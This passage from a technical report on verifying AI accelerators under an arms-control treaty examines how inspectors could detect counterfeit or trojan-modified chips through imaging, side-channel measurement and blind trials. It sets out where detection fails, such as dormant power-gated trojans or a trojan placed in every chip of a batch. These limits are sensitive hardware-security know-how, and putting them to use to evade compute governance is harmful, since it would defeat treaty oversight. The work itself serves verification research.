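Most of the argument so far relies on specifications, teardowns done for other purposes and reasonable guesses about what a forger could do. A blind trial would give more direct evidence. One team would build substitutes and mix them with genuine accelerators, and a second team would try to sort them without knowing how many were substitutes.

The substitutes should include the cases that matter for a treaty: a slower chip in a copied package, a fast chip made to look slow, the same computing die with better memory, the same design from a different fab, and a variant with its governance feature disabled. The organisers would report a separate score for each case, because an average could be misleadingly high if inspectors caught all the slow copies but none of the fast chips made to look slow.

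Thirty substitutes of a given kind could be enough for the trial. If inspectors could catch only 90% of that kind, they would have about a 4% chance of catching all 30, so a perfect score would be good evidence that they could catch more than 90%. Showing that they rarely accuse honest owners would take many more chips. To be similarly confident that fewer than one genuine chip in 1,000 raises a false alarm, they would have to examine about 3,000 genuine chips without a mistake. Most of these could go back to work afterwards if the tests were not destructive.

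Making the substitute chips would be the main expense. Relabelling a card or changing its firmware is cheap, but making a variant of a modern accelerator requires new masks and time at an advanced fab. The organisers could begin with chips from an older process and repeat the trial on a current one if the results were promising. They should give the forgers enough money and time, and let them study the genuine chips first, because a trial against a hurried forger would be weak evidence of what a state could do.

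Baker and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for verification technology in general: run pilot programmes, have world-class specialists attack the technology, then manufacture it. They suggest that intelligence agencies could carry out the attacks, or that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could run an international competition. When they wrote in 2025, many of the technologies they discussed had not yet been built or stress-tested.

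The organisers should also include some undeclared units made with the genuine masks, as a control. Inspectors should do no better than chance on these. If they do better, the two production runs must have differed in some unplanned way, and the organisers will have to check whether the same difference also helped inspectors identify the other substitutes.

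## Whether imaging can reveal a covert modification

A modified chip can pass tests of its speed, package and origin because it may differ from an unmodified chip in only a few of its billions of components. To find the difference, inspectors have to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph its circuit and compare the images with the design. For a modern accelerator, the photography alone could take years with one microscope.

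### From a chip to a map of its circuit

Much of a digital chip consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. The designer's software picks them from the foundry's library and arranges them in rows. A library typically has only hundreds of types, so inspectors can learn what each type looks like and check every copy against it.

They would work roughly as follows:

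1. Technicians take the chip out of its package, for example by dissolving the plastic in acid.
2. They polish or etch the chip down to the layer they want to see. They can work from the front, where the wiring is, or from the back, where the transistors are.
3. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the surface. A detector counts the electrons that come back from each point, and the count sets the brightness of one pixel.
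4. Each image covers only a tiny part of the chip, so the microscope takes thousands of them, overlapping at the edges. Software uses the overlaps to stitch the images into a map of the whole layer.
5. Software lays the design file over the map and compares each cell with the type that should be there.
6. People look at the mismatches and decide which are dirt, which are imaging errors and which are real.
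7. Technicians remove that layer and repeat the process on the next one.

The lowest layers show which cells are present, and the layers above them contain the wires connecting the cells. To recover the whole circuit, inspectors would have to trace the wires through every layer, a process called circuit extraction. Baker and colleagues point out that the chip industry already does this to investigate failures and to support intellectual property lawsuits. Analysts in those cases often know which part of the chip to examine, but inspectors looking for a trojan usually would not.

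### When the inspected state supplies the design file

Most research on this kind of inspection starts with a design file that the inspectors trust. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) assumes that the design was clean when it left the designer and that someone altered it on its way to the foundry or once it was there. The file is then a golden reference, and any real mismatch between it and the chip is evidence of tampering.

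If the inspected state supplies the file, a match shows only that the state built what it disclosed, including any hidden functions. The state might also keep two versions of the file, one for clean chips and one for modified chips, and hand over whichever matches the sample. Inspectors can prevent this by obtaining the file, or at least a hash of it, before they choose the chips.

Comparing cells on a chip with one another could miss a modification built into the foundry's cell library. Dorschel and colleagues' software learns what each type of cell looks like from up to 50 copies on the chip, keeping the features that most copies share. This works well if someone has altered a few copies. But if the state's foundry had altered every copy of a type, the altered version would become the reference and every copy would match it. Inspectors would need to work out independently what each type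 of cell does from its transistors and internal wiring. This seems manageable for a few hundred types, and they could reuse the results for other chips made with the same library.

Without a design file, inspectors could still compare several chips with one another. This might reveal a modified chip among clean ones, but it would miss a trojan that all of them share.

### Forty changes to four chips

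Researchers in Bochum, Germany, put the method to the test in a study they presented in 2023. A red team made changes and a blue team tried to find them. They used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. (These labels once described the size of a chip's features, but for recent generations they are closer to product names.)

According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, researcher Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and their design files. Moos could not alter the finished chips, so he altered the files. Comparing the chips with the files should reveal the same mismatch whether someone has changed the chip or the file.

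In *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues describe ten changes to each file. Six replaced a working cell with a different cell of the same size. The other four replaced filler cells, which fill gaps between working cells and do no computation. An attacker would probably look there for space to add circuitry.

The blue team prepared the chips from the back and took several thousand images of the lowest layers, without knowing what it was looking for or where. The table gives its results and those of a newer method that Dorschel and colleagues applied to the same images. The newer results cover only the six replacements of working cells on each chip.

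| Chip generation | Changes found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Working-cell changes found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nanometres | 7 of 10 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were working cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where the team missed three of six. Six is too few for a precise estimate, and the result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

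The false alarms look less serious. Fewer than one in 3,000 cells was wrongly flagged (496 of more than 1.5 million), and a person can look at each flagged cell and dismiss it. More than two thirds of the false alarms came from the 28-nanometre chip. Dirt may have caused some of these, since a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on a chip of that generation. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum suggest that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would help.

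Better software has also helped. Dorschel and colleagues' method finds the vias, the vertical connectors that show up as bright dots, and checks whether their positions fit the declared cell better than any other. It found every changed cell, including the three that the blue team had missed, without any new images. However, bright blemishes in the 65-nanometre images looked like vias and caused thousands of false alarms.

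This second result is weaker evidence than the first because the test was not blind. The 2023 study had already published pictures of the changes. The red team also appears to have chosen its replacement cells at random, whereas a state would choose changes that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues found that some cells with different functions look alike in these images, more often at 28 nanometres than on the older chips. They recommend that designers of high-assurance chips avoid such cells, and they expect this to have little effect on chip area or performance. A treaty could include this as a design rule.

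Neither study tested changes to the wiring between cells. The published design files contain only the outline and type of each cell, and the images show only the lowest layers. An altered wire higher up should be visible in principle, but inspectors would have to image the layer that contains it.

### Changes in the silicon itself

Some published trojans leave the wiring unchanged and alter only the doping, the small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal such a change. Researchers had assumed it could not, partly because dopant atoms are so sparse.

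Researchers used a test chip made with a 180-nanometre process. It contained an array of cells that looked almost identical under an optical microscope but had different doping. They polished the chip down to the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, and then examined it with an electron microscope.

The microscope detects doping indirectly, through the brightness of the chip's contacts. At a suitable beam voltage, more electrons leave the chip's surface than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged and pulls some of the departing electrons back. If a contact connects to a large conducting region, new electrons flow in and cancel much of the charge, so more electrons reach the detector and the contact looks bright. A contact with a small conducting region stays charged and looks dark. Doping determines the size of the region and therefore the brightness.

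The silicon under a contact can have either of two types of doping, and so can the larger region around it. Sugawara and colleagues could distinguish all four combinations at magnifications of 6,000 and above, where each had its own shade. At 1,500, one looked white and the other three looked black. An image at 6,000 covers a sixteenth of the area of an image at 1,500, so the contact layer could take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 images at the lower magnification would cover one layer of a small encryption circuit with about 15,000 logic gates. At the higher magnification, that could rise to about 1,200.

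The 2014 experiment showed that electron microscopy can detect changes in doping, although *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) still lists it among the methods that cannot. The chip in that experiment was many generations behind today's accelerators. Transistors have changed shape since then, and the contrast may be harder to obtain on a modern chip. Dorschel and colleagues accept that doping can be made visible, but they expect that getting uniformly good images of it across a whole die would be expensive and difficult.

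Imaging can reveal a doping change, but inspectors will miss it if they image only the wiring. They have to plan to look for it, which favours checking a small part of the chip.

### X-rays and infrared light

A non-destructive method would let inspectors examine a suspicious chip and then return it to its owner. X-rays pass through silicon and metal, and a computer can combine views from many angles into a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan. But resolution is a problem. Mirko Holler, a researcher at the Swiss Light Source, explains in the Swiss government's *New X-ray world record* that no X-ray lens can focus sharply enough to show structures as small as those in a chip.

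Ptychography produces X-ray images without a lens. The beam moves across the sample in small steps, a detector records how the sample scatters it at each position, and an algorithm reconstructs the sample's structure from the scattering patterns. The beam has to be extremely bright and coherent (its waves must stay in step), so the best results come from synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators the size of a large building.

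The table compares what several groups have demonstrated.

| Method | Resolution | Region imaged | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray ptychography, 2017 | 15 nanometres | 10 micrometres across | Synchrotron |
| X-ray ptychography of a tilted flat sample, 2019 | 19 nanometres | 49 by 49 micrometres | Synchrotron |
| X-ray ptychography, 2024 | 4 nanometres | About 5 micrometres across | Synchrotron |
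| Tabletop X-ray tomography, 2023 | Tested on a 130-nanometre process | Part of a chip | Laboratory instrument |
| Infrared imaging, 2023 | 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres per pixel | Whole chips up to 8 millimetres wide | Modified camera and infrared lamp |

The first three results come from the Swiss Light Source. *SLS-2*, a paper on the synchrotron's upgrade, describes how Holler and colleagues reconstructed part of an Intel chip in 2017. Their 2019 work was on a chip from the 16-nanometre generation. *LamNI*, a paper on the instrument used for that work, reports that the instrument can stitch scans together over an area of up to 12 by 12 millimetres, about a sixth of the largest die a fab can make.

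In 2024 Aidukas and colleagues used X-rays to image a commercial chip from the 7-nanometre generation at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* notes that the previous limit of about 15 nanometres was too coarse for the transistors in modern chips. X-ray resolution is now fine enough for chips much closer to today's accelerators than those in the Bochum study. But finding a trojan also requires imaging the whole chip, and X-ray imaging is still very far from doing that.

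Aidukas and colleagues recorded about 14,000 points per second, 170 times faster than before. Fattaruso reports in Physics Today that the imaging took 40 hours in total. At that rate, 40 hours yields about two billion points, each 4 nanometres wide, which together fill roughly 130 cubic micrometres. An 850 mm² die with circuitry 8 micrometres deep contains about 50 million such volumes. Fattaruso reports that the upgraded synchrotron could in theory image each volume in an hour, but the whole die would still take about 6,000 years, and a 1 mm² security block would take about seven years.

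Scans can be much faster if inspectors need less detail. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, scanned a cube 20 micrometres wide in under three hours. A security block of 1 mm² would need 2,500 such cubes, or about ten months of continuous scanning. The scans would be useful only if the images were sharp enough to show the cells.

X-ray imaging can also damage the chip, because the sharpest images generally come from tiny pieces cut out of it. The flat-sample technique needs less cutting, and *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* reports initial results from a similar instrument at the Advanced Photon Source, a US synchrotron. It also refers to earlier work on scanning a large sample in sections. Inspectors would still have to remove the chip from its server and send it to one of a few facilities worldwide. Huang warns that someone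 could swap or alter a chip on the way there or back, so inspectors would have to guard it throughout.

A laboratory instrument would ease this problem. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) reconstructed part of a 130-nanometre chip without a synchrotron and without cutting the region out, although they had to add a layer of platinum to the chip to generate the X-rays. The number of X-rays required rises with the fourth power of the image's sharpness, so making out details a tenth of the size takes about 10,000 times as many.

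Infrared imaging, by contrast, is cheap and quick but shows much less. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can still detect light slightly below that. Huang removed the infrared filter from a consumer camera, lit the back of a chip at 1,070 nanometres and photographed the lowest layer of metal through the silicon, using exposures of several seconds. Earlier researchers had done something similar with a machine that cost roughly a million dollars.

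The chip can stay on its circuit board, but the back of the silicon has to be exposed, as it commonly is in the type of package that large processors use. In a data centre, inspectors would first have to remove the heat sink and any lid beneath it.

Infrared imaging can show how many memory blocks a chip has, how large they are and where the main functional units lie. Huang estimates that even in a chip from a generation below 10 nanometres, imaging could determine the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns. It cannot show individual logic gates, which are less than a micrometre tall in a 28-nanometre chip. Imaging should therefore reveal a large added circuit, but it would not reveal a trojan of a few gates.

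Huang proposes to close part of this gap with self-tests, in which the chip checks its own logic and reports the result. A trojan would need extra circuitry to fake that result. If the test depends on enough of the chip's recent activity, the extra circuitry becomes large enough to see in infrared. Huang calculates that in a 28-nanometre chip, a few bits of added storage would alter several square micrometres. With smaller circuits, more added bits would be needed for the change to be visible, and the trojan's parts would have to sit close together. Inspectors would also have to trust the self-test's designers, which is again a problem if the chip was designed in the inspected state.

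Infrared imaging might be most useful in a treaty for extending the results of delayering to more chips. Inspectors could check a few chips thoroughly by delayering, which destroys them, and take infrared photographs of several hundred others. The photographs would show whether those chips had the same large-scale layout as the delayered ones, so the state could not easily submit one design to the laboratory and run a very different one in its data centres.

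### How long an accelerator would take

The chips imaged in the Bochum study were all smaller than a data-centre accelerator. The estimate below assumes a single die of 850 mm², about the size of each computing die in Nvidia's B300, with pixels 5 nanometres wide and a microscope that records ten million pixels a second. The pixel width and recording speed are illustrative, and the real figures could differ by a factor of ten or more.

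1. The die covers 8.5 × 10¹⁴ square nanometres. Each pixel covers 25, so one layer needs 3.4 × 10¹³ pixels.
2. At ten million pixels a second, that takes 3.4 million seconds, or about 39 days.
3. If neighbouring images overlap by 10% in both directions, as they do in the Bochum dataset, only 81% of each image is new. The time rises to about 49 days.
4. Modern chips have up to 100 layers. At 49 days each, 100 layers would take about 13 years.

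The table applies the same assumptions to smaller areas. The last column assumes 16 times as many images, the maximum increase that Sugawara and colleagues give for the contact layer.

| Area | One layer | 100 layers | Contact layer, checked for doping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole die, 850 mm² | 49 days | 13 years | 2.1 years |
| 5% of the die, about 43 mm² | 2.4 days | 8 months | 39 days |
| Security block, 1 mm² | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 22 hours |

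The 13-year figure is probably too high for a single die, because inspectors could use larger pixels for the upper layers, where the wires are thicker. Doubling the pixel width cuts the time by three quarters. But the B300 also has a second computing die, memory and an interposer, any of which could contain unwanted circuits.

The security block is small enough to image in a week. It probably needs less than 1 mm², because SMIC's best process would fit more than 100 million transistors in that area. For an area this small, removing the layers may take longer than photographing them. If a laboratory could remove one layer a day, 100 layers would take more than three months.

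To rule out a decoy root of trust, inspectors would also have to image the block's connections to the rest of the chip, so the middle row of the table may be more realistic than the last one. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may need to image the memory that holds the chip's firmware, ideally only the part with the code that runs first.

The computing would be a smaller obstacle. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about the Bochum study, Walendy, e7p and Becker note that imaging takes advanced laboratory equipment but ordinary computers can analyse the results. Dorschel and colleagues processed the images of the 28-nanometre chip on a laptop in just over a day, including two to four hours of human review. One layer of the full accelerator would produce about 42 terabytes of images at one byte per pixel, which is not much data for a government.

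False alarms would increase with the number of cells. If an accelerator had two billion standard cells (another illustrative figure) and the software wrongly flagged one in 3,000, people would have to examine about 670,000 cells, which would take one person about a year at ten seconds each. A problem like the bright blemishes in the 65-nanometre images would make the job more than ten times as long.

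### Three ways to work in parallel

If inspectors had to wait 13 years for a result, the chip would be obsolete long before they learned about a trojan. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could shorten the wait by dividing the work between layers, between chips and within each layer.

To divide the work between layers, technicians would polish 100 copies of the chip, each down to a different depth. With 100 microscopes, they could image all the layers at once, which would take 49 days on the assumptions above. This would destroy 100 chips instead of one, at a cost of $3 million if each chip costs $30,000, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. The microscopes would probably cost much more, but inspectors could reuse them.

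Inspectors also need several copies of each layer, because dust or a scratch may hide part of any one copy. Baker and colleagues propose imaging these copies in parallel too. Three copies of each of 100 layers would require 300 chips and 300 microscopes, and the job would still take 49 days.

A microscope could scan a layer with many electron beams at once. A hundred beams, each as fast as the single beam in the estimate, would finish a layer in about 12 hours. Baker and colleagues mention machines with 260,000 beams, though these draw patterns for chipmaking masks rather than take pictures. They also suggest slicing each chip at right angles to its surface, which would presumably let several microscopes work on different pieces.

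All of this would require more equipment, some of it more sophisticated, and the destruction of more chips. Splitting the layers between chips also has the disadvantage that no single chip is checked completely. This doesn't matter if every chip contains the trojan, because any chip the inspectors polish down to the affected layer will show it. But if only 1% of chips contain it, the inspectors would have to choose a modified chip and polish it to the right depth. With three chips per layer, they would have about a 3% chance of seeing a trojan confined to one layer, even after destroying 300 chips.

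Full imaging therefore makes most sense for checking a whole chip design, perhaps once for each new generation and again at random intervals during production. To catch a state that modifies only a small fraction of its chips, inspectors would do better to examine the same critical area on every chip they sample.

### Testing inspectors on a current accelerator

The Bochum study suggests a way to test whether imaging works on a modern accelerator. The manufacturer would supply several chips and their design files, and an independent organiser would secretly alter the files. Altering a file costs almost nothing compared with making a modified chip, so the organiser could make hundreds of changes, and the results would be much more precise. If inspectors found all of 100 changes of a given kind, they could be 95% confident of missing fewer than 3% of such changes.

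The changes should include new cells in place of filler, replaced working cells, altered wiring and altered doping. Specialists trying to defeat the inspection should choose the changes, since random ones may be easier to find. Some files should contain no changes, so that inspectors cannot assume there is something to find. The organiser would publish the detection rate for each kind of change, the number of false alarms per million cells, and the time, equipment and chips the inspectors used.

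Few companies would hand over the complete layout of a current accelerator. A cheaper first trial could use an open-source security block, made at an advanced fab as part of a larger test chip. This would test inspectors on modern transistors, and the estimate above suggests the imaging would take days. It would not show whether inspectors could cover a whole accelerator in time.

Inspectors should also repeat the search on a second copy of each chip. If they find a change only on the second copy, dirt or damage probably hid it on the first. If they miss the same change on both copies, they may need sharper images, a doping-sensitive method or a different kind of test.

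## Whether power and electromagnetic measurements can reveal a covert modification

Imaging a chip layer by layer destroys it, so inspectors could examine only a few accelerators this way. Measuring a chip's power draw, electromagnetic emissions and signal delays leaves it intact, and might let inspectors check many more. If a covert circuit changes these quantities enough, the modified chip will stand out from clean ones. Researchers have shown that this can work in simulations and on small devices. Accelerators are harder to check because a covert circuit can be a much smaller part of the chip and because clean chips also differ from one another.

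### Why an idle circuit still has an effect

Most trojans have a trigger, which waits for a chosen condition, and a payload, which acts once the condition occurs. One example from earlier was a hidden circuit that stops an operation counter when a particular 128-bit number appears in the chip's data. Even if the number never appears, the circuit affects the chip in several ways:

- Its transistors leak a little current whenever they have power.
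- The trigger adds electrical load to the wires it watches, so each wire needs slightly more charge and slightly more time to switch.
- Parts of the trigger switch whenever the data change, even though the whole number never matches.
- The payload puts an extra gate in the path to the counter, which delays the signal.

Currents also produce magnetic fields, so a probe near the right part of the chip may pick up the change. But an idle trojan does not always have a noticeable effect. Jin and Sullivan showed in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits* that a dormant trojan can escape advanced fingerprinting by using power gating, a standard way to cut power to unused circuits.

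The main difficulty is process variation. Transistors of the same design leave the fab with slightly different dimensions and doping, so one unmodified chip may leak more current or run more slowly than another. Jin and Makris's *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* puts the variation in delays at 5% for the older processes it considers, and higher for more advanced ones. Chips also change with use. *Gate Characterization Using Singular Value Decomposition* (Wei, Nahapetian and colleagues, 2012) lists ageing alongside process variation as a major obstacle to detecting hidden circuits. A profile made from new accelerators might therefore not fit ones that have spent two years in a data centre.

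### Agrawal's fingerprint of a batch

In 2007 Agrawal and co-authors proposed a way to separate the effect of a trojan from process variation. Jin and Makris call their paper a milestone in the field. The method has four steps:

1. Testers pick a few chips from a batch, run the same inputs on each and record a side channel such as power draw.
2. They take these chips apart to confirm that they are clean.
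3. They use the recordings to build a statistical profile of how clean chips behave and how much they differ.
4. They run the same inputs on the remaining chips and flag any whose recordings do not fit the profile.

Agrawal and co-authors tried this on circuits for RSA, a widely used encryption method. According to DSTO, Australia's defence science organisation, the team used two simple types of trojan, a counter that disabled the chip after reaching a set value and a comparator that altered a computation when it detected a fixed value. Jin and Makris report that the trojans ranged from 0.01% to 1.4% of the size of the main circuit.

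Agrawal and co-authors simulated the power draw rather than measuring it on physical chips. They imitated process variation by randomly altering the properties of the circuit's cells, at three levels of variation. Simple comparisons of power draw were inadequate because the trojans drew so little power. A statistical technique that separates the main patterns of variation between chips did much better, and the team reported detecting trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit.

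Jin and Makris say the method is useful when the trojan is relatively large and process variation is relatively low, but that it could miss small trojans if the variation reached ±7.5%.

Their own method measures signal delays instead, because a trojan that uses a negligible share of a chip's power may still slow one signal path noticeably. They simulated 990 clean chips and 800 with trojans, all with ±7.5% variation. Each chip was a small encryption circuit equivalent to 3,147 simple logic gates, and the smallest trojan was equivalent to four. For each chip, they calculated 10,432 delays and checked whether these fell within the range of the clean chips.

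In the reported tests, the method detected every trojan that altered a signal. The researchers also tested a trojan counter that only read a signal, and concluded that the method needed more development for trojans of this kind. This matters for a treaty because a trojan that stops an operation counter has to alter a signal, whereas one that leaks a secret key by radio might only have to read one.

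### Why more measurements are not enough

Two kinds of variation affect each reading. Measurement noise changes from one reading to the next, so averaging reduces it. Differences between chips stay the same however often inspectors measure them. If σ_chip is the typical difference between clean chips, σ_noise is the typical error of one reading and m is the number of readings per chip, the spread of the chips' averages is:

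**√(σ_chip² + σ_noise²/m)**

Suppose a chip draws 1,000 milliwatts during a test and a trojan adds 1 milliwatt. Clean chips typically differ from one another by 20 milliwatts, or 2%, and each reading has an error of 50 milliwatts.

| Readings per chip | Noise left after averaging | Total spread | Trojan's effect as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 mW | 53.9 mW | 1.9% |
| 100 | 5 mW | 20.6 mW | 4.9% |
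| 10,000 | 0.5 mW | 20.0 mW | 5.0% |

Nearly all the benefit of taking 10,000 readings comes from the first hundred. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution and inspectors set a power limit that 5% of clean chips exceed, about 5.5% of modified chips will exceed it, which is only slightly better than picking chips at random.

Measurements that vary less among clean chips work better. A chip with leaky transistors tends to draw more power in every test, so inspectors can compare its power draw in a test that exercises the suspicious region with its draw in one that does not. If the difference varies by only 0.5 milliwatts among clean chips, the same trojan shifts it by twice that amount. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean chips would then catch about 64% of modified ones.

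Even this imperfect test could spare many chips from destruction. If a state had modified 1% of its accelerators, inspectors relying on laboratory examination alone would have to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one modified chip. With a test that detects 64% of modified chips, they could measure about 470 and send only the roughly 26 it flagged to the laboratory, in addition to the few they destroyed to build the profile. About 23 of the 26 would be false alarms. This depends on finding a comparison that varies so little, and on the laboratory recognising the modification.

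### References other than a clean chip

Inspectors could compare measurements from identical regions of the same chip, a technique called self-referencing. It suits accelerators well because they contain many copies of the same processing unit. The copies were made under mostly the same conditions, so an extra circuit in one of them should be easier to notice. But a state could put the trojan in every copy, or in a part that has no copy, which may well be the case for a security block or an operation counter.

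Different measurements of one chip can also be checked against each other. For example, chips with faster transistors often leak more current, so high leakage in a slow chip would be suspicious. Wei and colleagues use many measurements of the whole chip to calculate the properties of individual gates. If no plausible set of properties accounts for all the measurements, the chip may contain a gate that is not in the design. They tested the approach on benchmark circuits, which are standard designs for comparing methods.

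A simulation can also substitute for a clean chip. The dissertation *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* proposes combining a trusted simulation with readings from process control monitors, which are simple test structures that fabs put on the chip or in the strips between chips on the wafer. The readings show how a particular production run turned out, so testers can adjust the simulation to match it. Treaty inspectors would need the design files and accurate models of the fab's transistors, both of which might come from the inspected state.

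Some recent methods sort the measurements into groups. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes software that converts each electromagnetic recording into a picture of its frequencies over time, extracts features with a neural network and looks for separate clusters. It also calculates how confident the user should be that the clusters are distinct. A trojan that turned on during some recordings might produce a second cluster, but a trojan that stayed dormant throughout probably would not. An always-on trojan poses the same difficulty, and *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) addresses this case.

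### Measurements on physical chips

*Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (Wang, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) describes an encryption chip made with a 65-nanometre process and with sensors built in. A grid of wires in the top two layers covers the chip. Switches at the crossings can connect the wires into coils of different sizes and positions, which pick up magnetic fields from the circuit below. The signal-to-noise ratio was 41 decibels, compared with 14.3 for an external probe, which is about 22 times higher when expressed as a ratio of voltages.

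The chip contained 28,806 standard cells and four trojans of 329 to 2,181 cells each, or 1.1% to 7.6% of the total. Wang and colleagues detected and located all four, each within 10 milliseconds and with fewer than ten measurements. They describe this as a 100% detection rate, but four trojans are too few to estimate the rate reliably. A method that misses half of all trojans would still find all four about 6% of the time.

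The trojans also had to be active to be detected. Wang and colleagues assume that every chip in the batch contains the trojan, so they look for the change when it turns on. Two of their trojans, including the smallest, are normally always on, and for the experiment they added an external signal to turn these off. An inspector would have no such signal, and so could not record the chip with the trojan off.

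*Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that detected dormant trojans. The researchers sent a radio signal towards the chip and recorded the reflection. The chip's electrical impedance changes as its transistors switch, which alters the reflected signal, and a trojan's added circuitry alters it further. They trained their method on one device and tested it on nine others. It detected the trojan in every measurement where one was present and raised no false alarms.

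This is encouraging because differences between the ten devices did not hide the trojans. But repeated measurements of one device are not independent evidence about other devices. The absence of false alarms on nine test devices is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 28% of devices, which would be far too high for checking thousands of accelerators.

The test trojans may also be easier to find than a government's would be. DSTO noted in its review of early work that most published trojans were simple and built only to try out detection methods and countermeasures.

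### From a test chip to an accelerator

Suppose an accelerator has two billion standard cells, the illustrative figure used earlier for imaging. Wang and colleagues' smallest trojan would then make up about 0.000016% of the chip, roughly one 70,000th of its share of their test chip. A trojan that made up 1% of the accelerator would have 20 million cells, far more than a state would need to interfere with a counter.

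If the accelerator drew 1,000 watts and every cell used an equal share, a 329-cell trojan would use about 0.16 milliwatts. A 2% difference between clean chips would be 20 watts, more than 100,000 times as much. Inspectors could improve the ratio by choosing inputs that keep most of the chip idle. Even if they could confine both the activity and the variation to 1% of the chip, the variation would still be about 1,200 times the trojan's power use.

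Measuring one small area at a time is more promising. *Novel Techniques for High-Sensitivity Hardware Trojan Detection Using Thermal and Power Maps* (Nowroz, Hu and colleagues, 2014) maps heat and power across the chip, so that a local change is not lost in the total. A magnetic probe can also measure a small area, and Wang and colleagues mention a commercial one 100 micrometres wide. On an 850 mm² die with two billion cells, a square of that width would contain about 24,000 cells, almost as many as their entire test chip. A trojan of 329 cells would again make up more than 1% of the area under the probe.

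There are about 85,000 such squares on the die. At ten seconds each, measuring them all would take around ten days per chip, and inspectors would have to remove the heat sink first. The real resolution would also be worse, because the probe picks up fields from a wider area the further it is from the circuit. In packages where the back of the die faces up, several tenths of a millimetre of silicon may separate the probe from the circuit. Inspectors could avoid most of the measurements by scanning only the security block and its connections.

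Power management also adjusts an accelerator's voltage and clock speed as its temperature and workload change, so running the same program twice may produce different recordings. Inspectors would want to hold both settings constant, but they would probably have to rely on the chip's firmware to do so, and a modified chip might detect the test. Components that smooth the power supply can also hide brief changes in current from an external meter. Stacked memory adds its own activity inside the package, including regular refresh cycles that continue when the computing dies are idle. Measuring the memory's power supply separately, or placing a probe directly over the computing die, might reduce this interference.

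On-chip sensors avoid some of these problems, but existing accelerators would not have them, and a state that makes its own chips would also make the sensors. In Wang and colleagues' design, the switches add 5% to the chip's area. They suggest either reverse-engineering the top two layers to check for tampering, since these are thick and relatively easy to examine, or having a trusted foundry make them. The treaty parties would have to agree to either arrangement before production began.

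Researchers have paid much less attention to finished AI accelerators than to small encryption circuits. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a 2025 review by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, discusses only one trojan-detection method, which examines the design before manufacture. The review also notes that testers can observe little of what happens inside a finished chip, and that AI hardware lacks a standard platform for security testing.

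### When every chip in the batch is modified

If a state's fab puts the same trojan in every accelerator, comparing chips within the batch reveals nothing unusual. The few chips that inspectors destroy for Agrawal's method will all contain the trojan. Imaging may expose it, in which case the inspectors don't need the electrical measurements. If imaging misses it, they will build their profile of a clean chip from modified ones. The remaining modified chips will then fit that profile, and a clean one might look suspicious.

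In *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine assume that an attacker modifies whole production lots, for example by altering a mask. Their sensors record how the supply voltage varies across the chip, and a model accounts for process variation. They tested the technique on 24 boards with FPGAs (configurable chips).

If only some production lots were modified, inspectors could compare the lots' average power, because differences between individual chips would partly cancel out. They would need to measure about 7,200 chips from each of two lots for the difference caused by the 1-milliwatt trojan in the earlier example to be three times its uncertainty. But the trojan changes the average by only 0.1%, and two clean lots could easily differ by more than that.

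Inspectors therefore need a reference from outside the batch, or one that does not depend on other chips.

| Reference | Could it expose a trojan that every chip contains? |
|---|---|
| Other chips in the batch | No |
| Identical regions of one chip | Only if some of the regions lack the trojan |
| The same chip at another time | Only if the trojan turns on or off between measurements |
| A simulation of the disclosed design | Yes, if the trojan is missing from the design files and the simulation is accurate enough |
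| Chips of the same model from an independent source | Yes, if differences between production runs are small enough |

If the state has altered foreign accelerators, such as Nvidia's, inspectors may be able to buy the same model elsewhere and use it to build their profile. If the accelerator is domestic, all the chips may come from one fab, so inspectors would have to rely on the simulation. The simulation also fails if the trojan is in the official design, because no golden model then exists, according to UNM's *Hardware Trojans I* (2018), a set of university lecture slides. Inspectors could then only search the design itself.

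### A blind test on chips with known insertions

The most direct evidence would come from measuring real accelerators, some containing trojans that the testers did not know about. This would be much more expensive than the imaging trial because the organisers would need physically different chips.

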